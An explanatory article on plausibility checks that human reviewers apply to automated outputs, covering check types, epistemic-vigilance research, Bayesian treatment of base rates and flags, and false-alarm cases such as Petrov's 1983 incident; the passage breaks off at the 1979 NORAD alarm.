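# Plausibility checks on the outputs of automated systems

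## What a plausibility check is and which ones experts use

In a plausibility check, a person or a program compares a system's output with background knowledge, without repeating the work that produced the output. Doctors, auditors, engineers and mathematicians all make such checks, often within seconds and without having a name for them. The checks matter more as automated systems produce more doses, risk scores, forecasts and proofs than anyone has time to verify.

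Suppose a calculator on a children's ward gives a dose of 1,500 milligrams of paracetamol for a child who weighs ten kilograms. The nurse can tell that the number is wrong without doing the sum, because an adult takes at most 1,000 milligrams at a time and a small child cannot need more than an adult. Probably a decimal point slipped and the right dose is 150 milligrams. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* traces pediatric dosing errors of tenfold or more to miscalculation and misplaced decimal points. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reviewed 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors, five of which produced ten times the intended infusion rate. In one, a doctor had ordered norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.03 milliliters an hour, and someone programmed the pump for 0.3.

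The nurse in the example is the *reviewer*, the person who decides whether to accept an output. A reviewer who marks the dose for a second look has raised a *flag*, which does not yet reject the dose. A reviewer who gives 150 milligrams instead has made an *override*, replacing the system's output with their own decision. A reviewer makes a *false rejection* by turning down a correct dose and a *missed error* by letting a wrong one through. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues report in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* that staff at a Mexican hospital intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that arose in prescriptions. Plausibility checks could not have caught all the rest, because a dose that is only slightly wrong does not look odd. One reason for missed errors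 is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output over other available evidence. It would lead the nurse to give the 1,500 milligrams despite seeing that the patient is a child.

A plausibility check is less thorough than full verification. To verify the dose, the nurse would weigh the child, look up the dose per kilogram and multiply. That takes longer, but it catches errors that a plausibility check misses. If the calculator had printed 180 milligrams, for example, the dose would have been wrong but seemed plausible. A plausibility check can also flag a correct output as an error, since correct outputs sometimes look strange.

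A plausibility check also differs from trust in the source. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes vigilance toward the source of a message (who to believe) from vigilance toward its content (what to believe). A plausibility check examines the content. A calculator's long record of accuracy is evidence about the source, and the reviewer may well give it weight, but it would support a printed 150 and a printed 1,500 equally.

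Finally, there are *surface cues*, features of presentation such as fluency or stated confidence that may or may not go with correctness. A dose printed as "1,500.00 mg" looks precise, but if the program formats every number to two decimal places, the decimals are no evidence that the dose is correct. The cue is tempting because people who present their work carefully sometimes also do the work carefully.

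### Seven checks

Reviewers use two main kinds of background knowledge in a plausibility check. A *base rate* is how often something of this kind is true or happens, before the reviewer considers the output. A *structural prior* is knowledge of what form a true output must take, based on physical limits, internal consistency, or how an agent would act. The nurse used a structural prior and did not need a count of past doses.

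The simplest way to use a base rate is to ask how often similar claims turn out to be true. If few do, the reviewer should want stronger evidence and can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much stronger. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, gave 600 people a news article about an experiment with a new psychotherapy for weight loss. Some read about a cognitive behavioral therapy, others about a "psychic reinforcement therapy" that used psychic messages. Identical results should persuade a reader less in the psychic case, and Thompson and Radell found that explaining the treatment's implausibility reduced belief in far-fetched results. The hard part is choosing the *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. A reader who classes the psychic treatment as a psychotherapy will use too high a rate, because new psychotherapies succeed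 fairly often and psychic ones do not. A single fact can also make the whole class irrelevant. Suppose a program predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Tuesday, as he does every week. A reviewer who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. A rare, decisive fact that the reviewer knows and the system does not is therefore called a *broken-leg cue*.

A magnitude check tests whether the output is a plausible size. A running watch that shows a kilometer in 40 seconds must have lost its satellite signal, because no one can run that fast. Since that limit is physical, the reviewer should reject the reading no matter how much other data from the same watch supports it. The limits on most drug doses are only customary, so the reviewer has to allow for unusual patients.

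Checking an output for internal consistency requires the least outside knowledge. A reader who knows nothing about a business can see that an invoice is wrong if its total is smaller than one of its lines. Sperber and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I am mute". They also describe claims that conflict only given a third belief. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession, because medical training takes many years. The conflict alone does not show which to doubt. Similarly, reviewers who find a conflict in an output know that something is wrong but still have to find out what.

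An *independent channel* is a second source of information that does not fail in the same ways as the first. Suppose the ward's calculator gave the wrong dose because a clerk entered the child's weight in pounds in a field for kilograms. A second calculator that reads the same record will give the same wrong dose, so their agreement is not evidence that the dose is right. Weighing the child on a bathroom scale would expose the error. This check is the closest to verification because it brings in new evidence, but it still does not examine the original calculation. It relies on the structural prior that a true output has other consequences, some of which should be visible elsewhere.

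A reviewer can also ask whether the output fits how a process or an opponent behaves. If a bank's software reports that a thief used a stolen card to pay the owner's electricity bill, the bank should doubt the report, because thieves do not do that. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned this way in 1983 when he doubted a warning of five American missiles, partly because a real first strike would have used many more. The check is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of the opponent. It is also the only check on this list that an opponent can study and exploit, by deliberately acting out of character.

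Experts also check whether a result is too good to be true. If a grading program gives every pupil in a weak class full marks, a leaked answer key is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement by the whole class. This check relies on base rates, since very large successes are rarer than mistakes that look like them. Several items on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong use the same reasoning. The check becomes outdated as systems improve, because their past results then understate how good a correct output can be.

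The last check is whether a sudden change in the output coincides with a change in how it is produced. If a hospital's infection count doubles in the week its laboratory installs a new analyzer, the analyzer is a more likely explanation than a real doubling of infections. Such counts seldom double within a week, new equipment often counts differently, and it would be a coincidence for a real outbreak to start on installation day. Reviewers can make this check only if someone has told them about the new analyzer, and they are often not the people who bought it.

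| Check | Rests mainly on | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| How often such claims are true | Base rate | Past frequencies, and which reference class fits |
| Magnitude and physical limits | Structural prior | Units, usual sizes, hard limits |
| Internal consistency | Structural prior | How the parts of the output must fit together |
| Independent channel | Structural prior | What else would be visible if the output were true; how each source fails |
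| Behavior of a process or opponent | Structural prior | The mechanism, or the opponent's aims and habits |
| Too good to be true | Base rate | The best past results, and how often errors imitate success |
| Sudden change with a new system | Base rate | Normal variation, and the date on which the system changed |

### What people do without instruction

People check plausibility without being taught to. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which guard against being misinformed by others. People ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, and they compare the message with what they already believe. Comparing it with everything they believe would take too long, so in this account they use only the few related beliefs that come to mind as they understand the message. Sperber and colleagues describe the result as imperfect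 but say it takes little effort. The imperfection matters for reviewers because a nurse may know the adult maximum and still pass the 1,500 milligrams if nothing on the screen brings the maximum to mind.

When a claim conflicts with what a listener already believes, the response depends on how reliable the source seems and how well founded the belief seems. If a drunk announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If Gil, who looks about 22, says that he is 29, the listener believes him and drops their own guess. When both the source and the prior belief seem reliable, the listener has to revise their trust in one of them, and usually has to think about which.

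The psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, calls the content side *plausibility checking*. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) defines it as comparing communicated information with one's existing beliefs. The more the two conflict, the likelier people are to reject the information, though good arguments or trust can overcome the rejection. In the paper's pilot study, 151 Americans judged which of two squiggly lines was longer. On the crucial pair, 71% chose the wrong line, which looked longer. They then saw answers attributed to earlier participants, whose performance they had been able to follow on nine previous pairs. Of those who had been wrong, 82% switched to the answer of someone who had been right every time, and 58% to that of someone whose confidence had matched their accuracy. In a later experiment, participants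 who read a description of the expert's competence instead of seeing it deferred significantly less. Reviewers may respond differently to software than these participants did to other people's answers about lines, but the results suggest that months of watching a system be right will weaken a reviewer's plausibility checks more than a published accuracy figure will.

Mercier has also argued that people err more by rejecting good information than by believing bad information. The largest body of data on this comes from news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated true and false headlines. Participants told the two apart well (a large standardized difference of 1.12) and were somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true (a small difference of 0.32). That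 supports Mercier's view, but the false headlines in nearly all these studies came from fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers may pick claims that are unusually easy to doubt. Three of the papers instead took headlines from news outlets as they appeared. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false, and their errors leaned toward belief. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on which falsehoods people meet, so we can't infer from the headline studies which way people err when judging doses or risk scores.

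A rival school holds that people believe a claim first and need effort to reject it. The view is called Spinozan because Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already means accepting it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about invented word meanings, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), also by Gilbert's group, gave participants false information about a criminal defendant and found that mental load led them to believe it and affected the prison sentences they recommended. Mandelbaum, in *Thinking is Believing*, concludes more generally that nobody can entertain a proposition without believing it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, add evidence that people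 rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times, even the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. They accept that people can screen out implausible claims, but regard the screening as a separate, fragile process that mental load disables.

Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether Gilbert's sentences were true, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reran Gilbert's experiment with statements about the real world. Participants more often mistook false statements for true ones than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and more often mistook true statements for false ones when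 they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, traced part of this to guessing, because people who had forgotten whether a statement was true guessed according to how plausible it sounded. However, Ford and Nadarevic did not distract their participants, and Porot and Mandelbaum object to that sort of comparison because distraction is what is supposed to prevent people from rejecting false statements. They add that a habit of guessing "true" would be hardly better than gullibility.

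The dispute over mental architecture remains open, but both accounts imply that a reviewer who has many outputs to clear in little time, and no stake in any of them, will check poorly. On the Spinozan view, a busy reviewer lacks the capacity to reject an output, and on the vigilance view, people put little effort into checking what isn't relevant to them. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies the Spinozan account to people looking up health information online, who may cut verification short when pressed for time.

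### The two errors

A reviewer's decision and the truth of the output combine in four ways. The percentages in the table are adapted from an imaginary example in Pfänder and Altay, in which groups A and B judge the same kind of material.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct acceptance (A 50%, B 80%) | Missed error (A 20%, B 50%) |
| **Reviewer rejects** | False rejection (A 50%, B 20%) | Caught error (A 80%, B 50%) |

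Both groups accept correct outputs 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so by that measure they are equally discerning. But group A catches 80% of the errors and rejects half of the correct outputs, while group B accepts most of the correct outputs and misses half of the errors. A study that reported only catch rates would make group A look like the better reviewers.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other, because plausibility comes in degrees and correct and wrong outputs overlap along the scale. The reviewer has to choose a cutoff. If the ward questions only doses above five times the usual amount, it will catch every tenfold error and question hardly any correct doses, but it will miss every twofold error. If it lowers the limit to one and a half times, it will catch the twofold errors but also question doses that a doctor raised on purpose for a very sick child.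 Being more suspicious is not the same as judging better. In Pfänder and Altay's data, participants were much more skeptical of headlines that clashed with their politics, but they were not significantly better at telling true ones from false ones.

To reduce both errors at once, the reviewer needs a better way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, such as a better reference class, a broken-leg cue or an independent channel. Failing that, the ward can make one of the errors less disruptive. If a flag leads to a two-minute call to the prescriber, the nurses can reasonably question many more doses than if every flagged dose went undelivered.

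## When probability theory says to reject an improbable output

Whether to reject an improbable output depends on how improbable it was beforehand and on how easily the system could have produced it by mistake. Bayes' rule combines the two. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, equals odds of 1 to 4.

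odds after the output = odds before the output × P(this output | claim true) / P(this output | claim false)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". The odds before the output come from the base rate. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the system produces this output when the claim is true than when it is false. A program that prints "safe" for every bridge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its output should not change the reviewer's opinion.

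### A good alarm for a rare event

Suppose an alarm watches for an event that occurs in one case out of 10,000. It sounds in 99% of the cases where the event occurs (its hit rate) and in 1% of the cases where it does not (its false-alarm rate). The odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the odds after it are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. This means that when the alarm sounds, the chance that the event has occurred is only about 1%.

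Counting cases makes it less strange that most alarms are false. In a million cases, the 100 real events set off 99 alarms, and the 999,900 uneventful cases set off 9,999. Axelsson (2000) gives the same numbers for a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on software that detects computer break-ins, and admits finding the result surprising.

Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. If the alarm in the example caught every event instead of 99% of them, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 99 to 100. If its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the ratio would rise to 9,900, and about half of all alarms would be real. Adding a second, independent alarm of the original quality would help almost as much, because the two ratios would multiply to 9,801.

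### Hume, Price and the lottery

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a version of this argument in a 1748 essay on miracles. He wrote that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". When someone reports seeing a dead man come back to life, Hume compares the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken with the chance that the man really came back to life, and rejects whichever is less likely. Witnesses often lie or make mistakes, and all experience is against resurrection, so he rejects the report.

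*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) credits Hume with implicitly identifying the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Hume's rule works well for a yes-or-no test. If one person in a million has a genetic condition and the test is wrong for one person in a thousand, a wrong result is much more likely than the condition, and only one positive result in 1,002 is correct. The rule also correctly implies that a positive result from this test is more likely true than false once the condition affects more than one person in a thousand.

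Richard Price, the minister who had published Bayes' essay on probability after Bayes died, replied to Hume in 1767. He observed that newspapers mostly print unusual events, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Readers who followed Hume's rule would reject all these reports, because each event is rarer than a false report. If two-thirds of the reports were true, those readers would be wrong two times out of three. Price also noted that any particular lottery result is enormously improbable, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of the draw. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth".

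Some improbable reports are probably true, as Price argued, and others are probably false. Imagine a lottery with a million tickets and a clerk who reads out the winning number correctly 99% of the time. The clerk announces 718,204. In 100 million draws, that number would win about 100 times, and the clerk would read it correctly about 99 times. The clerk would also make about a million mistakes. If these were spread evenly over all the numbers, only about one would be a false announcement of 718,204. The announcement is therefore 99% likely to be true, although the number had only a one in a million chance of winning.

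Suppose that a tenth of the clerk's mistakes are announcements of 718,204, perhaps because someone printed it on the form as an example. Then 100 million draws produce 100,000 false announcements of 718,204 and still only 99 true ones, so the announcement has about a 0.1% chance of being true. The base rate is the same as before and the clerk is still right in 99% of draws, but a mistake is now much more likely to produce this number.

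Millican corrects Hume's rule by comparing the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that particular event. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, Hume's original comparison is off by a factor of 999, because a mistaken report could give any of 999 wrong numbers.

Even when mistakes are spread evenly, some reports of rare outcomes are not credible. Millican describes a daily draw with four outcomes, each 100 times rarer than the one before, and a newspaper that reports the result correctly 97% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly among the three wrong outcomes. A report of the most common outcome is 99.99% likely to be true, the second 49%, the third about 1% and the rarest less than 0.01%. The most common outcome occurs so often that, for each of the other outcomes, false reports made when the most common one occurred outnumber the true reports. This does not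 happen in an ordinary lottery because every number is equally rare.

Price overstated his case in another example, where he claimed that a witness who is wrong one time in ten deserves 90% confidence even when reporting that someone drew the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. If the witness can only say "black" or "white", every mistake about a white ball produces a report of a black one. In 1,000 draws, the witness would on average see ten black balls and report nine of them correctly, but would also report 99 of the 990 white balls as black. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball, or about 8%, would therefore be true.

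| Report | Base rate | Chance of this report if true | Chance of this report if false | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a rare event | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| One black ball among 99 white | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 8% |
| Lottery number, mistakes spread evenly | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| Lottery number, a tenth of mistakes on it | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

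A reviewer needs to know which mistakes a system tends to make. A 1,500-milligram dose for a small child is suspect partly because of its size and partly because slipped decimal points are common. A bank balance of $4,817.36 was also very improbable beforehand, but no common mistake is especially likely to produce that amount. A balance of exactly $0.00 is more suspicious, since many programs print zero when they can't find a record.

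### Counting the base rate twice

Price's newspaper example works because he defined the newspaper's accuracy as the share of its reports of unusual events that are true. He supposed that this share is two in three, a figure that already reflects how rare such events are. The alarm's 99%, by contrast, is the share of real events that set off the alarm, which does not depend on how many real events there are. Millican notes that Price seems to slide from one kind of probability to the other.

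Reviewers can also wrongly reject an output by counting an event's rarity twice. Suppose a program gives a 70% chance that a card payment is fraudulent, at a bank where 1% of payments are. The program is *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the payments it rates at 70% turn out to be fraudulent. The reviewer remembers that fraud is rare and multiplies the program's odds of 70 to 30 by the base-rate odds of 1 to 99, which gives 70 to 2,970, or about 2%. But the program's figure already includes the 1% base rate. To raise the probability from 1% to 70%, the evidence about this payment must have favored fraud by 231 to 1. Out of 1,000 payments with this rating, 700 are fraudulent, and the reviewer would let them all through.

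The same calculation would be correct for a program that was trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments and never adjusted for the real fraud rate. Developers often balance the training data this way because real fraud is too scarce to learn from. Without the adjustment, a rating of 70% reflects a base rate of 50% and means only that the evidence favors fraud by 7 to 3. At a bank where 1% of payments are fraudulent, the probability of fraud is then about 2%. The reviewer cannot tell from the rating which kind of program produced it, so someone has to find out which base rate the developers used.

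Double counting can also make an estimate too high. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who adjusts an AI recommendation for key test results without realizing that it already takes them into account. If a test favors a disease by 10 to 1 and the AI gives even odds after including it, a physician who counts the test again will get odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. In the paper's model, the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information. Whether the human alone, the AI alone or the two together make the best decisions depends on how much those parts overlap and how far the human overlooks the overlap.

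### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule applies to the reviewer's own checks as well. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the check's catch rate, and *f* its false-flag rate, which is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Of all outputs, a share *ed* are wrong and get a flag, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* are correct and get one anyway. The chance that a flagged output is wrong is therefore

P(wrong | flag) = *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

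For a check that catches 60% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of correct ones, the table shows how the flags change as the system improves.

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs flagged, per 10,000 outputs | Correct outputs flagged, per 10,000 outputs | Chance that a flagged output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

The check is equally good in all three rows. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by *d*/*f*, which is 12 here, but those odds start lower when the system makes fewer errors. For a flag to mean a 57% chance of error again at an error rate of 1%, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.5%.

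The catch rate may also fall as a system improves, because developers tend to remove the absurd errors first, and the errors that remain look more like correct outputs. If the catch rate in the second row fell from 60% to 30%, a flagged output would have only a 6% chance of being wrong. This figure doesn't account for reviewers who stop paying attention to flags that are usually false.

### When to override and when to look again

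Whether 11% is high enough to act on depends on the harm each choice would do. Suppose that giving a wrong dose does 100 units of harm and withholding a correct one does 10. Calling the prescriber does 1 unit of harm, and the prescriber always knows the answer. If *p* is the chance that the dose is wrong, giving it does 100*p* units of harm on average and withholding it does 10(1 − *p*). Calling does the least harm on average when *p* is between 1% and 90%. Without calling, the nurse should give the dose below 1% and withhold it above 90%.

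If the nurse cannot reach anyone, they must either give the dose or withhold it, and they should withhold it if *p* exceeds 9%. If a flag puts *p* at 11%, the nurse should therefore withhold the dose even though it is probably correct. If the harms were reversed, as they might be for an emergency drug, the nurse should give the dose unless *p* exceeded 91%.

The losses assigned to calls and errors also affect how useful the check is. When the program is wrong 10% of the time, 4.5% of the unflagged doses are wrong too, so with these losses the nurse should call about every dose and the flags make no difference. When the error rate is 1%, only 0.4% of unflagged doses are wrong, and the nurse should call about only the flagged ones. Over 1,000 doses, that reduces the expected loss from 1,000 units to about 456. At an error rate of 0.1%, the flags reduce it only from 100 units to about 91. A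 quick check is therefore most useful when a system is accurate enough that verifying every output isn't worthwhile but still makes errors that matter.

Most overrides are harder than withholding a dose because the reviewer has to supply a different answer. If a flagged diagnosis has a 57% chance of being wrong, it still has a 43% chance of being right. A doctor who is right in 30% of such cases should not replace it with their own diagnosis, but should order another test, or keep the system's diagnosis if there is no time for one. This problem does not arise with a yes-or-no output, because if one answer is wrong the other must be right.

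### Facts that the system lacks

The broken-leg cue comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Meehl generally favored the formulas but made an exception for such cues.

Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Tuesday, or odds of 9 to 1, but he broke his leg that morning. If a leg broken that morning is 1,000 times as common on Tuesdays when such men stay at home as on Tuesdays when they go out, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, which is less than 1%. This adjustment does not count the injury twice, because the formula had no information about it and would have given 90% either way. A reviewer can check for double counting by asking whether the output would have been different if the fact had been different. A judge who raises a defendant's risk score because the defendant is 19 counts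 age twice if the score already includes it.

A fact the system didn't have may still be too weak to overturn its prediction. Suppose the reviewer knows only that the man looked tired, and that tiredness is twice as common on evenings when he stays at home. The odds that he will go fall from 9:1 to 9:2, which still makes him 82% likely to go. Reviewers who treat tiredness like a broken leg will override many correct predictions.

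An organization can also give its reviewers information that the system lacks. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection in which the agency deliberately gave the algorithm only historical information, while the workers also knew about the current concerns. The algorithm and the workers complemented each other, and the paper suggests that withholding some information from the algorithm may have helped. It argues that giving an algorithm more data is not necessarily better when people make the final decision.

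### How a surprising output affects trust in its source

The calculations so far assume the system's accuracy is known. A reviewer is usually unsure of it, and a strange output is also evidence about how accurate the system is.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have a simple model of this. A source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers as if by flipping a coin. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a source is reliable, and the source asserts a claim that the reviewer considers 1% likely. In 10,000 such cases, the source would be reliable in 9,000 and would assert the claim in 90 of them, always correctly. It would be unreliable in the other 1,000 and would assert the claim in 500 of them, five times correctly by luck. Once the source has asserted the claim, the chance that the source is reliable therefore falls from 90% to 15% (90 out of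 590), while the chance that the claim is true rises from 1% to 16% (95 out of 590).

Trust falls this steeply because a coin-flipping source would assert the claim half the time. If an unreliable source instead picked a lottery number at random from a million, it would be as likely as a reliable source to announce 718,204, so the announcement should not affect the reviewer's trust. A surprising output lowers trust only if an unreliable source would produce it more often than a reliable one.

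The reviewer could also double count the source's possible unreliability, which the 16% already takes into account. If the reviewer notices that trust in the source has dropped to 15% and reassesses the same claim using that lower figure, the claim's probability falls to about 1%, as if the source had never reported it.

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows sources of any reliability, including those that are wrong more often than chance. Such a source is *anti-reliable*, and its assertions are evidence that the opposite is true. If a used-car dealer is right only 20% of the time when comparing two cars, a buyer who had no preference should be 80% confident that the car the dealer ranks lower is better.

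Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people reason in these ways. In one experiment, 99 people, mostly from Lund University's e-mail lists, rated how convincing some claims were from 0 to 10, then rated the claims again after learning who had made them. For instance, some heard from a clinical nurse specialist that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others heard it from a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72. In a companion experiment, 131 people instead rated the sources before and after reading their claims. Expected claims, such as that drinking plenty helps a cough, raised a source's rating by 0.45 points, while unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12.

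Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 79 people in each. Reliable sources again made claims more convincing (by 2.23 points) and unreliable sources made them less convincing (by 1.73). Expected claims again raised trust in the source, by 0.51 points. But trust fell by only 0.2 points after unexpected claims, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so that result was inconclusive.

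A final experiment with 416 people measured how convincing they found a claim instead of asking about reliability. Some participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim to someone else, and then rated a neutral claim from the same source, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Others rated only the neutral claim. Participants found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Most of the difference came from the unexpected claims, which lowered the rating by 0.56 points compared with no earlier claim, although Collins and colleagues did not treat that comparison as conclusive.

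The results suggest that people lower their trust at least modestly after a surprise. The evidence for anti-reliability is weaker than it looks, because participants first saw each claim with no source attached and may have assumed that somebody sensible had made it. Learning that the source was a drug addict would then make the claim less convincing even to someone who thought that drug addicts' claims carry no information either way.

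Participants lowered their trust in sources that made unexpected claims, even though nobody had shown the claims to be false. Collins and colleagues warn that this could drive groups apart, since each group will come to distrust anyone who disagrees with it. A reviewer with a mistaken idea of what is plausible could lose trust in an accurate system in the same way, and would then find its next correct output easier to reject. Verifying some of the surprising outputs would prevent this, because the reviewer could then base trust on how many were true.

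### Choosing a reference class

These calculations need a base rate, and every case belongs to many classes with different rates. Suppose a dosing program is wrong for 1% of patients overall but for 20% of newborns. With the check described above, a flagged dose has an 11% chance of being wrong for patients in general and a 75% chance for newborns.

A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer past cases. Suppose the program has dosed only four newborns with a certain rare drug and got two of them wrong. That is an error rate of 50%, but a true rate of 20% or 80% could easily have produced the same record. One compromise is to add some extra cases based on the broader class. If the 20% error rate for all newborns is counted as 20 extra cases with four errors, the combined record is six errors in 24, or 25%. The right number of extra cases depends on how much the error rate varies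 from drug to drug.

If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, someone who knows nothing else about a particular delinquent from a broken home has no better estimate of that person's chance of reoffending than 80%. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, used this example to object to any step from a class to an individual, arguing that the individual's chance does not follow from the class figure. He was right that further facts about the person could raise or lower the estimate, but someone who has such facts should use them to adjust the 80% instead of discarding it.

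Sometimes the dispute is about whether a case belongs to the class. Millican points out that a Christian can agree with Hume that the dead stay dead and still believe that Jesus rose, because they disagree about whether God intervened in that one case, and counting ordinary deaths won't settle that. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and thought that the prince reasoned correctly. The prince had only ever seen liquid water, but he had seen it only in a warm climate, so his experience included no cases like the one in the report.

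Old base rates mislead in a similar way because they reflect conditions that no longer hold, as AI forecasters have repeatedly found. If fraud at the bank doubles from 1% to 2% of payments while the program still assumes 1%, a payment it rates as 70% likely to be fraudulent is actually about 82% likely to be. An outdated error rate can do more damage. If a new version of a system is wrong 1% of the time but reviewers still believe the old figure of 10%, they will think a flagged output is probably wrong. If they reject every flagged output, they will reject about eight correct ones for each wrong one.

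To measure a system's error rate, reviewers have to verify a random sample of all its outputs, since examining only the flagged ones would leave out the errors that the check missed. They have to repeat this when the system changes. If errors are rare, the sample has to be large. If reviewers verify 300 outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

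## Accidents and near misses in which a check worked, failed or was not made

Reviewers who face a strange output rarely know the rates that these calculations need, and some have only minutes to decide.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States. The count soon rose to five, and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, says that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew that he had been right. Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the satellite, an American missile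 base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

The main reason Petrov gave for his decision, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The alert had passed all 28 or 29 security levels required for a detected launch, and he doubted that a real launch could have done so under those conditions.

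His last reason was that radar operators had seen no missiles. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which according to Forden and colleagues gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites might give 30.

Accounts of the Petrov incident differ. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov took no action, while the BBC reports that he called headquarters. The warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case the people he was advising already knew about them. The research institute Chatham House says that he checked other satellites and their readings matched the first. Matching readings are hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, which depends on the exact position of one satellite.

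The small number of missiles was good evidence against an attack. Suppose that one real attack in 50 would have begun with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all malfunctions would have shown so few. The count would then have divided the odds of an attack by 25, taking an officer from even odds to a probability of about 4%. But Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds were 50-50 and was never certain. If he meant the odds after he had considered the count, the check had left him unsure whether the attack was real, and the right decision depended on how much harm each mistake would do.

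Petrov's rule would have led him to reject a warning of a real strike if the strike was small. The Soviet Union would then have lost about half its warning time, but it would still have had its radars, and five missiles could not have destroyed its ability to retaliate. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy was to launch only when under attack. Rejecting a real warning would therefore have done much less harm than starting a nuclear war by mistake, unless the missiles were aimed at the Soviet leadership. Soviet leaders feared such a strike in those years, and it would have needed fewer missiles than an attack on the whole arsenal.

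### The NORAD alarms

Petrov's rule would not have exposed an American false alarm four years earlier, because that warning looked just as a first strike should. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack.

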